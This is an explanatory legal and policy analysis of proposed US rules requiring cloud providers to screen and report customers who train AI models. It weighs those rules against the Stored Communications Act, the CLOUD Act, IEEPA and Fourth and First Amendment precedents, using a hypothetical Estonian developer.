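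One reason may be that Commerce used its export-control powers to issue the rule without publishing a draft for comment. Another is that the rule mainly concerns companies abroad, while several of the 2024 letters focused on Americans who would have to show identification. Those objections are weak against a check on corporate headquarters. Confidentiality is a stronger objection, especially if data centers give chip sellers lists of their customers. Commenters could ask the Bureau to accept certificates of total use instead of customer lists, and to set a minimum shareholding for the ownership check.

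Microsoft wants the government to go further. According to The News International's *Microsoft urges US cloud providers to screen AI customers* (2026), its president, Brad Smith, was due on 8 December 2026 to renew his call for a law or rule requiring US cloud providers to screen customers who develop AI on their machines and to report potentially questionable behavior. Smith presented screening as extra protection against the misuse of open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download and modify. Microsoft was also asking Congress for AI legislation with a power to pause deployments.

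Such a mandate would extend to the American data centers that the November rule seems to leave out. It could also be much more intrusive. A provider can find out where a company is headquartered without watching its activity, but to notice questionable behavior it has to monitor how customers use its machines. In 2024 Microsoft asked Commerce to drop data collection that it considered burdensome and ineffective. The two positions are compatible if the new duty covers only a few large AI developers and defines which of their actions trigger a report. Without such limits, providers would have an incentive to report harmless customers to avoid penalties for missing a dangerous one.

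## The Stored Communications Act and the CLOUD Act

The Stored Communications Act, a federal law from 1986, would be an obstacle to a rule that made cloud providers report their AI customers. It bars companies that store or process other people's data from giving customer records to the US government unless officials use legal process or an exception applies. Congress could write a new exception into a screening law of the kind Microsoft wants, but Commerce cannot create one by regulation. Critics of the 2024 proposal argued that the AI reports in section 7.308 would force providers to break the Act. The CLOUD Act of 2018 extended US demands to data stored abroad but still required legal process.

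### Which providers and records the Act covers

The Act applies to electronic communication services, such as email, and to remote computing services. The U.S. Code's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure § 2712* defines a remote computing service as "the provision to the public of computer storage ..." over an electronic communications system. Renting out AI chips over the internet fits that description. CDT pointed out that Commerce defined cloud infrastructure in very similar words, so most providers covered by the 2024 proposal would also fall under the Act.

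Section 2702, which appears in the U.S. Code's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure § 2701*, protects content and customer records differently. A provider may not knowingly disclose a customer's content to anyone unless a listed exception applies. Kadaka Labs' content would include its code and training data. It would probably also include the finished model weights, because the section covers material a computer creates by processing what the customer sent.

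This protection applies only if the provider holds the content solely to store or process it and has no permission to look at it for other purposes. Cloud contracts often contain such a limit, according to BSA (2024), a software trade association whose members include Microsoft and Oracle.

For customer records, the Act prohibits disclosure only to a "governmental entity", which means a US federal, state or local agency. A data center could therefore give a chip seller its customer list, as it might under the November 2026 rule, without violating the Act. The Act also does not stop a provider from giving a foreign activist's name to her own government, although other laws or the provider's contract might.

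A provider may give records to US officials without legal process if the customer consents, or if it needs to disclose them to run its service or protect its own property, for example when a customer attacks its machines. It may also disclose them if it believes in good faith that someone faces death or serious injury and that officials need the information without delay. CDT noted that the kind of national emergency a president declares over foreign hacking does not meet this last test. Another exception covers reports to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children.

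### What officials need for each record

When no exception applies, 18 U.S.C. § 2703 requires officials to get a subpoena, a court order or a warrant, depending on the data.

Officials can obtain a fixed list of basic subscriber information with a subpoena. The subpoena can come from a grand jury, a trial, or an agency with statutory subpoena power, and usually no judge reviews it beforehand. For other customer records, officials need a court order, which requires "specific and articulable facts" showing reasonable grounds to believe that the records are relevant and material to an ongoing criminal investigation. With a warrant, which requires probable cause, they can also obtain content.

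The table applies these rules to Kadaka's data. The first six rows cover what a report under section 7.308 would contain.

| Record about Kadaka | Category in the Act | What officials need |
|---|---|---|
| Company name, address, telephone, email | Basic subscriber information | Subpoena |
| Card or bank account used to pay | Basic subscriber information | Subpoena |
| Internet address and time of each connection | Basic subscriber information, at least in part | Subpoena, or possibly a court order |
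| Estimated operations in the training run | Other customer record | Court order |
| Start and finish dates of the run | Other customer record | Court order |
| Training practices, security measures, past breaches | Other customer record, or content | Court order or warrant |
| Code, training data, model weights | Content | Warrant, in practice |

BSA classed the connection log as basic subscriber information, while CDT thought that officials might need a court order for the internet addresses. BSA's reading is stronger for most entries, because the statutory list of subscriber information includes "records of session times and durations" and "any temporarily assigned network address". CDT's reading is more plausible for a log of every administrative action, which would show what Kadaka's engineers did as well as when they signed in.

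Training details could fall into either of the higher categories. BSA argued that they count as content if they reveal the "substance, purport, or meaning" of a communication. A description of how Kadaka filtered its training data might do that, but this does not appear to be true of a provider's own estimate of computing operations based on billing data.

The law is less clear about the founders' files. The subpoena list covers the subscriber's name and address, and the subscriber is Kadaka, not its owners. The founders' home addresses and passport details therefore seem to be other customer records, which require a court order. An ownership check would give providers more sensitive data, but officials might need stronger grounds to demand it than to demand the company's address.

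The entry for content includes "in practice" because the statute also lets officials obtain some content from a remote computing service with a subpoena or court order, if they notify the customer. Large providers insist on warrants because of constitutional objections.

The FBI can also request customer records through national security letters, which do not need a judge's approval. A senior official must first certify that the information is relevant to an investigation of international terrorism or foreign spying. The U.S. Code's *Counterintelligence access to telephone toll and transactional records* requires each letter to specify a person, entity, telephone number or account. The FBI can request a customer's name, address, length of service and billing records of communications, and it can forbid the provider to reveal the request.

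CDT stated that such letters can apply to remote computing services. But the section names only providers of wire or electronic communication services, so it is unclear whether it applies to a company that only rents out chips. It applies more clearly to a large cloud provider that also offers email, at least for the email accounts. In both cases, the FBI has to choose its target first, and the letter would not cover Kadaka's training plans.

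Officials can also ask a provider to preserve existing records for 90 days while they seek legal process, and can renew the request for another 90. Commerce wanted providers to keep identity records for two years, and BSA proposed a maximum of 90 days. But a preservation request works only if officials already suspect an account, so it could not replace the two-year requirement.

Kadaka might never learn of a demand for its records, because the Act does not require officials to notify the customer. In 2025 a federal appeals court placed some limits on this secrecy. During an investigation, the government had wanted to decide for itself which subpoenas the social network X had to keep secret from users. According to *DC Circuit Strikes Down Social Media Subpoena Gag Order*, the court held that a judge must decide whether the statutory reasons for secrecy exist.

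### Whether standing reports would break the Act

These rules are the basis for the argument that reporting customers to Commerce conflicts with the statute. Commerce is a governmental entity, so a provider that reported Kadaka's name, payments and training run would be giving it customer records without a subpoena or order. CDT, SIIA and BSA found no exception that applied, and the Global Network Initiative complained that Commerce had not explained how providers could comply with both the rule and the statute.

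Two former officials, Robert Litt and Richard Salgado, made the same argument before most of the letters arrived. Litt had been the top lawyer at the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. Salgado had worked on computer crime at the Justice Department and later ran Google's responses to law enforcement. Their article, summarized in Morrison Foerster's *The Commerce Department's Stored Communications Act Problem* (2024), concluded that disclosure without legal process appears to conflict with the Act. Their government experience makes the argument harder to dismiss as a trade association's complaint about costs.

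The wording of section 2703 supports the critics. An agency may require customer records "only when" it meets one of the listed conditions. Under one of them, officials investigating telemarketing fraud can obtain a suspect's name, address and place of business with a written request. Congress lowered the requirement for that problem but has not done so for AI training.

A court order could not authorize the reports either. Judges can grant one only for records relevant to an ongoing criminal investigation, and it is not a crime for a foreign customer to train a large language model. The follow-up questions in the 2024 proposal had the same problem, because they would have let Commerce demand more customer information without legal process.

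The reports would have covered only foreign customers, so the argument depends on whether the Act protects them. It does, at least when their data is in the United States. In *Suzlon Energy v. Microsoft* (2011), an Indian company sought emails from an Indian citizen's Microsoft account for a civil fraud case in Australia. The Ninth Circuit appeals court refused the request, reasoning that the Act protects "any person" who uses a covered service, not only Americans. The court left open whether the Act protects emails stored abroad.

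The case concerned content and a private litigant, but the ban on giving records to officials uses equally broad terms, "subscriber" and "customer". Congress has since confirmed that the law covers foreigners by adding a procedure for providers to contest some demands for the content of customers who are neither US persons nor US residents. Kadaka's records would therefore have much the same statutory protection as those of a startup in Ohio.

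SIIA also objected to the requirement to record customers' internet addresses over time. It argued that this would amount to using a pen register, a device or program that records the addresses of communications but not their content. US law generally forbids using one without a court order. If SIIA were right, the objection would apply to the identity program as well as the AI reports.

This argument is weaker because the pen-register law exempts providers that log traffic to operate their service or protect it from abuse, as cloud providers already do. The law also allows logging with the user's consent. SIIA's point has some merit for logs that a provider would keep only because the government might want them later, but the provider could ask customers to consent to these at sign-up.

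### Emergency powers against a specific statute

Commerce's best reply rests on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) of 1977, the authority behind both executive orders. The law's *Presidential authorities* section in the U.S. Code lets the president require any person "to keep a full record of" transactions involving foreign property interests and to provide complete information about them "in the form of reports or otherwise". In its ordinary sense, that language covers a report on a foreign company's training run. The power remains available because the president has extended the emergency over foreign hacking for a year beyond 1 April 2026, according to the Federal Register.

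CDT replied that a general power cannot override a detailed statute on the same records. A court would probably agree. The Stored Communications Act is the later law, and Congress has amended its list of exceptions several times without adding one for IEEPA. The two laws are also compatible, since IEEPA still lets the government demand reports from banks, shipping companies and AI developers. Commerce could answer that IEEPA is the more specific law on foreign transactions. But on that reading, a president who declared an emergency could collect the records of every foreign cloud customer without a subpoena, and the protection for foreigners would mean little.

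Commerce might instead argue that a demand under IEEPA is itself an administrative subpoena. The argument is plausible if officials ask a provider about one suspicious account. A rule that applies in advance to customers nobody has identified looks much less like a subpoena. Even if a court accepted the argument, Commerce could obtain only basic subscriber information, not the training details.

In *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), six Supreme Court justices held that IEEPA's power to "regulate" imports does not include a power to impose tariffs. Three of them added that Congress must speak clearly when it delegates major powers, even in emergency statutes. Opponents of customer reports could cite the case against a broad reading of IEEPA, but it helps them only a little, because the statute explicitly mentions records and reports, while it never mentions tariffs. The record-keeping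 language also fits CDT's view that Commerce may make providers keep customer files.

IEEPA also protects anyone who acts in good faith under a regulation from liability in court. If a provider reported Kadaka as the rule required, Kadaka would probably lose a lawsuit against the provider, even if Commerce should never have issued the rule. It would be better for a provider or trade association to ask a court to set the rule aside. The Stored Communications Act also lets people seek at least $10,000 from the United States for a willful violation, but it is unclear whether receiving reports under a published regulation would count as one.

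IEEPA does not let the president regulate most imports and exports of information, or personal communications that transfer nothing of value. A developer that posts a free model online might invoke the exception for information. Either exception is harder to apply to Kadaka, which pays a company to run 4,000 chips.

### Consent, private leases and reports from the developer

A provider could try to avoid the conflict through its terms of service, in which Kadaka would agree at sign-up that the provider may report large training runs to Commerce. The Stored Communications Act requires "lawful consent" but does not define it. A neighboring statute on video rental records requires written consent on a form separate from any that sets out the customer's other legal obligations. Congress put no such requirement in the Stored Communications Act, which suggests that a contract clause could be enough.

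The consent clause is open to challenge because the government would be requiring it. If an agency could order every provider to obtain consent as a condition of service, it could remove the Act's protection without asking Congress. A court would have reason to doubt that such consent was voluntary, especially if all US providers imposed the same terms. A specific notice that Kadaka signed before a large rental would be stronger evidence of consent than a sentence in a long contract. But the founders would have little say as individuals, since the Act requires only the customer's consent, and the customer is the company.

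Consent is easier to defend under the export rules. Suppose a US cloud provider operates a data center in Poland and needs a license to serve a company from Shanghai. Naming the company in the application could conflict with the Stored Communications Act, if the Act applies to that service. Because the company wants the license, the provider can reasonably ask it to consent to being named. If the company refuses, it loses access to a controlled product, but the provider does not have to report the company.

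Some of the largest AI developers may fall outside the Act because of how they obtain compute. In a colocation center, the operator supplies the building, power and cooling, and the customer brings its own machines, so the operator is more a landlord than a provider of "computer storage or processing services". A company that builds and runs a data center for a single developer under a private lease does provide processing, but it could argue that it does not offer it "to the public". However, a company willing to sign such leases with any suitable customer arguably serves the public, even if it negotiates each contract separately.

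CDT's fallback, limiting the AI reports to providers outside the Act, would therefore have odd results. The Act would protect Kadaka, which rents from a public cloud, but might not protect a much larger developer in a dedicated data center. A government interested in the biggest training runs might accept that. The fallback would also give developers near the reporting threshold a reason to stay with public clouds.

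A California appeals court raised a different doubt about coverage on 23 July 2024. It reasoned that the ban on disclosing content did not cover Snap and Meta because both companies could use their customers' content for their own business purposes. *Privacy Protections of the Stored Communications Act Gutted by California Court* (Pell and Salgado, 2024) warned that the ruling greatly weakened the ban. The California Supreme Court agreed to review the decision. A cloud provider whose contract keeps it out of customers' data has a stronger claim to be covered than a social network does. The separate ban on giving records to officials has no condition about a provider's access to content.

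The most promising way around the Act is for the developer to report its own training runs, because the Act restricts what providers disclose about customers but lets customers disclose what they like about themselves. BSA proposed that foreign customers notify the US government when they use a very large amount of compute, for example 10²⁶ operations. Kadaka could perform at most about a fifth of that in its sixty days, so it would have nothing to report. The provider would check that a customer had given notice, but would not collect details of the customer's model or send them to Commerce.

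This arrangement depends on the developer's honesty, and the provider's check only partly guards against dishonesty. A customer could split its work among several providers and stay below the threshold at each one. If a provider told Commerce that a customer had failed to give notice, it would again be disclosing information about that customer. The provider could instead refuse to rent out the chips, since the Act does not oblige it to serve anyone. BSA wanted developers eventually to report to their home governments, which would share the information with one another. Under that plan, Kadaka would report to Estonian officials, though US officials might still receive the information.

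### The Microsoft Ireland case

The Stored Communications Act originally contained no provision for customer data that a US provider stored abroad. In December 2013, as part of a drug investigation, the Justice Department served Microsoft with a warrant for the emails in one account. Microsoft handed over the account information it held in the United States but refused to produce the emails, which were on a server in Dublin.

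*Access to Data Across Borders* (Daskal, 2017) sets out both sides of the dispute over emails Microsoft stored in Ireland. Microsoft argued that a US warrant could not reach them. The government replied that Microsoft's employees could retrieve the emails from inside the United States, so the search would take place there. A trial court sided with the government, but a federal appeals court ruled for Microsoft in 2016.

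If Microsoft was right, a company's choice of server could put evidence beyond the reach of American investigators, even when the suspect and the crime were in the United States. But the government's position meant that a US warrant could require a company to break the law of the country where it stored the data. The Supreme Court heard the case in February 2018, but Congress changed the statute before the justices ruled.

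Congress passed the Clarifying Lawful Overseas Use of Data Act, or CLOUD Act, in March 2018. CRM Buyer reported that the Supreme Court then dismissed the case at the request of both sides, and that the Justice Department obtained a new warrant under the amended law.

### What the CLOUD Act changed

The new rule, 18 U.S.C. § 2713, requires a provider to meet its duties to preserve and disclose any content or customer record within its "possession, custody, or control", whether or not the data is in the United States. If a US provider stores Kadaka's account file in Frankfurt, an American prosecutor can demand it with the same legal process as for a file in Virginia.

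AWS's *Clarifying Lawful Overseas Use of Data (CLOUD) Act* notes that the law applies to any provider with operations in the United States, including foreign companies. Moving from a US cloud to a European one with an American branch may therefore not put Kadaka's data beyond the reach of US authorities. That would depend partly on whether the company subject to US law can obtain data held by its European affiliate.

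In *Unpacking and Updating the CLOUD Act*, Daskal (2026) argues that the law changed neither the standards nor the process for compelling data, so it is not the new surveillance power that critics sometimes call it. An official who needed a court order for Kadaka's usage records before 2018 still needs one. Commerce therefore cannot use the CLOUD Act to answer the objection to standing reports.

Figures from Amazon suggest that US demands for business content stored abroad are rare. AWS states that it has not given the US government any enterprise or government content stored outside the United States since it began reporting the number in 2020. This statistic is the company's own, and it excludes names, payment details and connection logs, which are the records that customer screening produces. It would also leave out content that Kadaka stored in an American data center.

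Encryption can protect content but not subscriber information. If Kadaka alone holds the key to its stored weights, the provider can hand over only encrypted data. But the provider has to know whom to bill, and a screening rule would require it to keep identity records it can read.

The CLOUD Act also lets providers contest demands that conflict with foreign law, based on what courts call comity, or respect for another country's laws and interests. A provider has 14 days to ask a court to cancel or change a demand if it reasonably believes that the customer is neither a US person nor a US resident, and that disclosure would create a material risk of breaking the law of a qualifying country. The judge considers both countries' interests, the penalties the provider could face, the customer's ties to the United States, and whether investigators could get the information another way.

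This would help Kadaka very little. A country qualifies only if it has a CLOUD Act agreement in force with the United States and gives providers similar rights to object. Neither Estonia nor the European Union has such an agreement. The procedure also covers only content, so a provider could not use it to protect even a British customer's name or payment record. Providers can still object on other grounds, for instance that a court order for records is unusually broad or burdensome.

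Justice Department policy may protect business customers more. Since 2017 the department has advised prosecutors to seek a company's data from the company itself, where practical, rather than from its cloud provider. The department can withdraw this guidance at any time. Daskal recommends that Congress write the policy into law, in which case Kadaka would usually know about a demand for its files and could contest it.

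### Agreements with foreign governments

Foreign police had the opposite problem before 2018. Salgado (2025) explains in *Witness Statement of Richard Salgado and Exhibits* that US law generally prohibited American providers from giving content to foreign governments, even when a country that respects the rule of law sent a valid demand in a legitimate case. British detectives investigating a crime in London might need American authorities' help to read a British suspect's messages.

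The CLOUD Act lets the US government sign agreements that remove this obstacle. A partner country can then send orders for non-Americans' data directly to US providers. Only the United Kingdom and Australia have agreements in force, and Daskal reports that negotiations with the EU and Canada have stalled. The agreements matter mainly for content and live interception, because even without them the Stored Communications Act does not stop providers from giving basic customer records to foreign governments.

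A partner government might use a CLOUD Act agreement for more than Congress intended, as a dispute over encryption has shown. The British government ordered Apple to provide access to encrypted data stored in its cloud, and Apple withdrew its strongest encryption option from British customers in February 2025. According to Daskal, Britain used its agreement to support the demand, although the US statute bars agreements from creating new duties to decrypt. She proposes explicitly banning this use. Salgado told Congress in June 2025 that a few changes to the Act, along with more agreements, would protect against such threats.

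## Bank records, hotel registers and the US Constitution

Congress could write an exception for AI reports into the Stored Communications Act, but a screening rule would still have to comply with the Constitution. The Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches and seizures, and since the 1970s courts have had to decide how that applies to records a business holds about its customers.

Either the customer or the provider might sue over a cloud screening rule. The customer would claim that officials had intruded on its private affairs, and the provider would claim that officials were taking its business records without proper procedure. Customers usually lose because of the third-party doctrine, under which people generally give up Fourth Amendment protection for records they share with a business. Providers have done better in recent cases. The table gives the likely strength of each claim,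 ignoring for now that Kadaka Labs is Estonian.

| What a rule makes the provider do | Customer's claim | Provider's claim |
|---|---|---|
| Collect identity data | Weak | Weak |
| Keep it | Weak | Weak |
| Report it unasked | Weak, except for content | Fairly strong against broad, regular reports; weaker against rare ones |
| Hand it over on demand | Weak, except for content | Strong if the provider has no chance to object first |

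### Why banks have to keep files on their customers

The Bank Secrecy Act of 1970 requires banks to keep records of their customers' identities and transactions, and to report some transactions to the Treasury. A bankers' association, a bank, several depositors and the American Civil Liberties Union challenged it. In *California Bankers Association v. Shultz* (1974), the Supreme Court upheld the law and its regulations by six votes to three.

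Justice William Rehnquist reasoned that a bank gives the government nothing by only keeping a record, since officials still need legal process to see it. He also rejected the argument that the law unfairly conscripted banks, because they were parties to the transactions and had their own stake in them. The decision is the government's best precedent for the identity program in the 2024 proposal. Like the banks, a cloud provider has its own reasons to know who is paying for 4,000 chips. It has less reason to want the home addresses of Kadaka's founders, but a court would probably consider that requirement a modest addition.

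The reporting duty covered cash transactions above $10,000. The majority found it reasonable because such transactions were abnormally large and the bank already had much of the information. The Court did not decide whether the reports violated depositors' rights, because none of those who sued had said they made transactions that large.

Justices Lewis Powell and Harry Blackmun cast two of the six votes, but Powell warned, in an opinion Blackmun joined, that extending the reports significantly would raise difficult constitutional questions. He wrote that financial records can reveal a person's activities, associations and beliefs. The decision therefore gives less support to reports on everyone than to reports on a few unusual transactions.

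Two years later, the Court ruled on a depositor's claim in *United States v. Miller* (1976). Federal agents investigating an illegal whiskey distillery in Georgia had used subpoenas to get Mitch Miller's checks and deposit slips from two banks, which did not tell him. The Court held that he had no Fourth Amendment interest in these records, even though the Bank Secrecy Act required the banks to keep them. As Justice Elena Kagan summarized the reasoning in *Chatrie v. United States* (2026), Miller had voluntarily given the information to the banks and had taken the risk that they would pass it on.

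Together, the two decisions worked against customers. In 1974 the Court allowed the government to require banks to keep records, partly because officials would need legal process to see them. In 1976 it held that customers had no constitutional right to contest that process. Justice Thurgood Marshall had foreseen this problem in his 1974 dissent, pointing out that depositors' suits were premature until the government asked for the records, but that depositors might have no claim once the bank had them.

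Congress softened the result with the Right to Financial Privacy Act of 1978, which often gives bank customers notice and a chance to object. The act protects only individuals and partnerships of up to five people, so it would not help a company like Kadaka even if it applied to cloud providers.

### Location data and the limits of the third-party doctrine

The Supreme Court has since created an exception for location data. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), police investigating a string of store robberies had compelled phone companies, without a warrant, to produce records of the cell towers a suspect's phone had used. The Court held that obtaining seven days of these records was a search, because they gave a detailed picture of the suspect's life and he could hardly avoid creating them.

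On 29 June 2026 the U.S. Supreme Court extended this to shorter periods and to data held by Google. A man had robbed a credit union in Midlothian, Virginia, and police obtained a warrant for data on phones within 150 meters of it. Google first supplied anonymous records for 19 users. The police narrowed the list to nine and then to three, and Google named those three, one of whom was Okello Chatrie. The Court held that the police had conducted a search even though they looked at only two hours of his movements. It left the lower court to decide whether the warrant was valid.

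The law firm WilmerHale's *The Fourth Amendment Moves to the Cloud* (2026) explains that six justices agreed there had been a search, but only five joined Kagan's opinion. Those five compared Google's location records to emails, photographs and documents, which people reasonably regard as their own even when a company stores them. Kadaka's code, training data and model weights fit that description well. A rule that made providers send them to Commerce without a warrant would be hard to defend under the Fourth Amendment, at least for American customers.

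But Kagan distinguished telephone numbers and bank records from location data, and left the older cases standing. A provider's bill for Kadaka's chip hours looks much more like a bank record than location data. The provider creates it for its own purposes, and it shows little about any individual. Renting thousands of chips is also a deliberate commercial decision, whereas the majority thought phone users could not sensibly avoid leaving location data.

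Justice Neil Gorsuch would have abandoned the third-party doctrine and asked whether the data were Chatrie's property. He noted that Chatrie could edit, export or delete his location history. Kadaka would have a strong claim under that test to its stored weights, which it can delete, but a poor claim to the provider's invoices because it has no power to delete them.

A customer's most promising claim would concern the connection log, because an internet address often gives a rough location. If a freelance journalist administered a rented server from her phone, two years of entries might show which cities she visited and when. She could argue that this resembles the data in *Chatrie*. The government would answer that internet addresses are far less precise than Google's 20-meter readings. Several federal appeals courts refused to extend *Carpenter* to internet addresses before the 2026 decision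 in *Chatrie*, so she would probably still lose, though that outcome is less certain since *Chatrie*. A claim over logins to a company account would be weaker.

In 2016 the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) demanded records from the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase about customers the agency could not yet name. After a judge narrowed the demand, Coinbase produced records on more than 14,000 customers, including James Harper. He sued, arguing that the IRS had searched his private papers. In 2024 the First Circuit appeals court ruled against him, finding that the account records were much like those in *Miller* and belonged to Coinbase. In June 2025 the Supreme Court declined to hear the case, by then called *Harper v. O'Donnell*.

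Harper's loss matters for cloud customers because the demand covered thousands of people whom officials did not individually suspect. But it was a single demand about past years, and a judge had reviewed and narrowed it. A standing duty to report future customers would lack both the fixed period and the judicial review.

### Hotels, Airbnb and the provider's own claim

Los Angeles used to require hotels to record each guest's name, address, vehicle and method of payment, and to keep the records for 90 days. Some guests, including those who paid cash, had to show photo identification. Any police officer could demand to see the register, and an owner who refused could go to jail for up to six months.

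A group of hotel owners challenged the inspections but not the duty to keep registers. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court ruled for them 5–4. It held that an owner must be able to take an objection to a neutral decision-maker before being penalized for refusing. An administrative subpoena would be enough if the owner could contest it. The guests' rights played no part in the result, so the third-party doctrine did not help the city.

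If Commerce could immediately inspect Kadaka's file at a provider's office, the same principle would entitle the provider to a chance to object first. That right protects Kadaka only indirectly, since the provider may prefer to cooperate with its regulator.

The city also argued that hotels were a "closely regulated" industry, which officials may inspect with less procedure. The Court had recognized only four such industries: liquor sales, firearms dealing, mining and automobile junkyards. It refused to add hotels because they posed no clear and significant risk to public welfare and because ordinary licensing rules did not make them closely regulated. Commerce would have trouble fitting general cloud hosting into this category. It would have a better argument for exporters of advanced chips, who already need licenses and must keep records for inspection.

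*Airbnb v. City of New York* (2019) involved the reporting requirement most similar to the AI reports. In 2018, New York passed an ordinance requiring rental platforms to report every month on their hosts, so that the city could find illegal short-term rentals. The reports would have included names, addresses, contact details and income from each listing. Airbnb and another platform, HomeAway, sued on their own behalf. In January 2019, federal judge Paul Engelmayer blocked the ordinance with a preliminary injunction before it took effect.

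Engelmayer found that the platforms had a privacy interest in customer records that they kept confidential, partly for competitive reasons. The ordinance demanded those records in bulk and indefinitely, whether or not the city suspected a particular host, and gave the platforms no chance for review before they had to comply. This made it very different from a subpoena about one host. The parties settled in 2020, and the city adopted a narrower law with quarterly reports.

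Like the New York ordinance, the AI reports in section 7.308 of the 2024 proposal would have covered customers whom no one suspected, possibly in very large numbers. Cloud providers also keep their customer lists confidential, as the businesses covered by the ordinance do.

Commerce could bring the rule closer to those upheld in *California Bankers* by setting a high compute threshold. A training run that used tens of thousands of chips would be unusual, as large cash payments were in 1974, and the provider would already know its approximate size. Commerce could also point out that the 1974 decision relied on the government's broad power over foreign commerce to uphold a separate requirement to report money carried across the border.

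A short report on the size and dates of a very large foreign training run would therefore probably survive a provider's Fourth Amendment challenge. A report on Kadaka's training practices and past security breaches is harder to defend, because the provider would have to get that information from its customer. No appeals court has settled where the limit is. The New York decision is persuasive, but it came from a trial judge at a preliminary stage and does not bind other courts.

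The 2026 export rules are less vulnerable. An exporter submits a list of Chinese chip users to obtain a license, and it can avoid submitting one by declining the sale. Many of the data centers affected by the November rule belong to foreign companies operating abroad, and it is doubtful that those companies have Fourth Amendment rights.

If a rule went further and required providers to inspect what customers run, providers could become agents of the government. In *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989), the Supreme Court treated drug tests by private railroads as government searches because federal rules required or strongly encouraged them, though it upheld the tests as reasonable. Looking up Kadaka's company registration is unlikely to count as a search, but scanning its code for signs of a dangerous model could, even if the provider reported only suspicious cases. Microsoft's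 proposed duty to report questionable behavior would raise this problem if providers had to read customer content to comply.

### Customers outside the United States

Foreigners abroad have much weaker constitutional claims. In *United States v. Verdugo-Urquidez* (1990), the Supreme Court held that the Fourth Amendment did not apply to a search of a Mexican citizen's homes in Mexico. American drug agents, working with Mexican police, had searched them without a US warrant while he was under arrest in the United States. Chief Justice Rehnquist read the amendment's phrase "the people" as covering the national community and those with a sufficient connection to the country.

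Kadaka would argue that its case is different because its files could be on a server in Virginia, while the agents in 1990 had searched property in Mexico. But Rehnquist's reasoning about "the people" does not depend entirely on where the property is. A sixty-day chip rental seems a weak connection to the United States, and an Estonian company with no American office would probably lose. The founders would have an even weaker claim to a file that the provider keeps for its own compliance.

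An American journalist in Istanbul keeps her constitutional rights while abroad. The provider also keeps its own rights when it serves foreigners, just as Airbnb could sue without relying on its hosts' rights. A lawsuit by its American provider is therefore Kadaka's most realistic constitutional protection. US law on foreign-intelligence surveillance also protects foreigners abroad less than it protects Americans.

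The lasting files under the 2024 proposal would have been on foreigners, who are least able to challenge the use of those files in an American court.

### Anonymous speech and association

The Consumer Choice Center's complaint that identity checks threaten free speech has some basis in constitutional law. Ohio fined Margaret McIntyre $100 for handing out unsigned leaflets against a school tax, under a state law against anonymous campaign literature. In *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995), the Supreme Court struck down the law and held that the First Amendment protects a speaker's choice to remain anonymous.

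Requiring hosting companies to identify customers who rent small servers could deter anonymous speakers like McIntyre. Suppose a police officer in Ohio wants to run an anonymous website about misconduct in his department. If his hosting company must establish who he is, it creates a record that his superiors might later seek, so he might decide not to publish.

A cloud identity rule would let a customer who publishes online stay anonymous to readers, whereas the Ohio law in McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission required McIntyre to put her name on her leaflet. Many hosting companies also already have their customers' payment details. A court would probably regard the identity check as a lighter burden than Ohio's rule, particularly if officials needed a subpoena or court order to see the customer's file.

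The Constitution can also protect an association's membership list. Alabama demanded the lists of the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People (NAACP), a civil-rights group whose members had faced threats and lost jobs when their names became known. In *NAACP v. Alabama* (1958), the Supreme Court held that the state could not make the group name its ordinary members.

In *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021), the Court struck down a California rule that made charities report their major donors to the state. California had collected the names from tens of thousands of charities but rarely used them to begin investigations. The Court objected to gathering so much sensitive information in advance when the state could have asked for it in particular cases. An advocacy group could use that reasoning against a rule that made cloud providers report customers in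 bulk, if the reports revealed who belonged to the group. The reasoning would be harder to use against a rule that let the files stay with the provider.

Neither argument helps commercial AI developers much. Kadaka's provider knows who is renting the 4,000 chips, and the founders do not need anonymity to express an opinion. Customers of the same cloud provider have not joined together to promote a cause. Kadaka might argue that a model or its code is expression, and US courts have sometimes treated computer code as speech. But a duty to report the size of a training run does not stop anyone from training or publishing the model. Kadaka would also have to overcome the Supreme Court's 2020 ruling that foreign organizations operating abroad have no First Amendment rights.

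The free-speech objection is therefore strongest against identity checks on small accounts in the United States and weak against a rule that covers only customers who rent very large amounts of compute.

### Whether bank screening has spread to new purposes

The history of bank screening helps test the fear that officials will find new uses for customer files. Congress originally aimed the Bank Secrecy Act at tax evasion and other crimes, then added counterterrorism after the September 2001 attacks. In November 2026 the Treasury proposed adding immigration status.

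On 17 November, the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) issued the proposal, which concerns the beneficial owners of businesses with bank accounts. According to WilmerHale's *FinCEN Proposes Revisions to Beneficial Owner Information Collection* (2026), it would confirm that banks may ask about an owner's immigration status and permission to work when other risk factors justify the question. It would also stop banks from accepting an individual taxpayer identification number in place of a Social Security number. The tax authorities issue these taxpayer numbers to people who cannot get a Social Security number, including many immigrants without permission to work.

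FinCEN and other agencies had already issued an advisory in June on financial risks connected with people who lack permission to work, and three bank regulators had followed in July with guidance on lending to them. The FDIC (2026), the federal agency that insures bank deposits, confirmed that the November proposal implements Executive Order 14406. Newsroom America's *FinCEN Proposes Rule to Strengthen Customer Due Diligence Requirements* (2026), a summary of the Treasury's announcement, describes the extra information only as useful for "mitigating risk or addressing supervisory concerns" and does not mention immigration.

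The proposal would reduce some collection, because banks would not have to identify a business's owners again each time it opened another account. It would not require banks to ask every owner about immigration status or to send the answers to immigration officers, but a bank has a reason to ask if its regulator has described a group of customers as risky. WilmerHale warned that Congress, states or a later administration might investigate whether banks had supplied information to help immigration enforcement. Comments on the proposal are due by 19 January 2027.

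In 2026, FinCEN went further than allowing questions and ordered banks in Minnesota to report outgoing international transfers of $3,000 or more even when nothing looked suspicious, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker's *FinCEN Narrows Minnesota Geographic Targeting Order*. The reports had to include the recipient's date of birth, phone number and email address, although the recipient was often not the bank's customer. They also had to state whether the money came from public contracts or benefit programs. FinCEN later narrowed the order. Lawyers from the same firm suggested in Law360's *Data Collection Push Signals New Era For Bank Compliance* that the order and the president's directive might be part of a wider shift.

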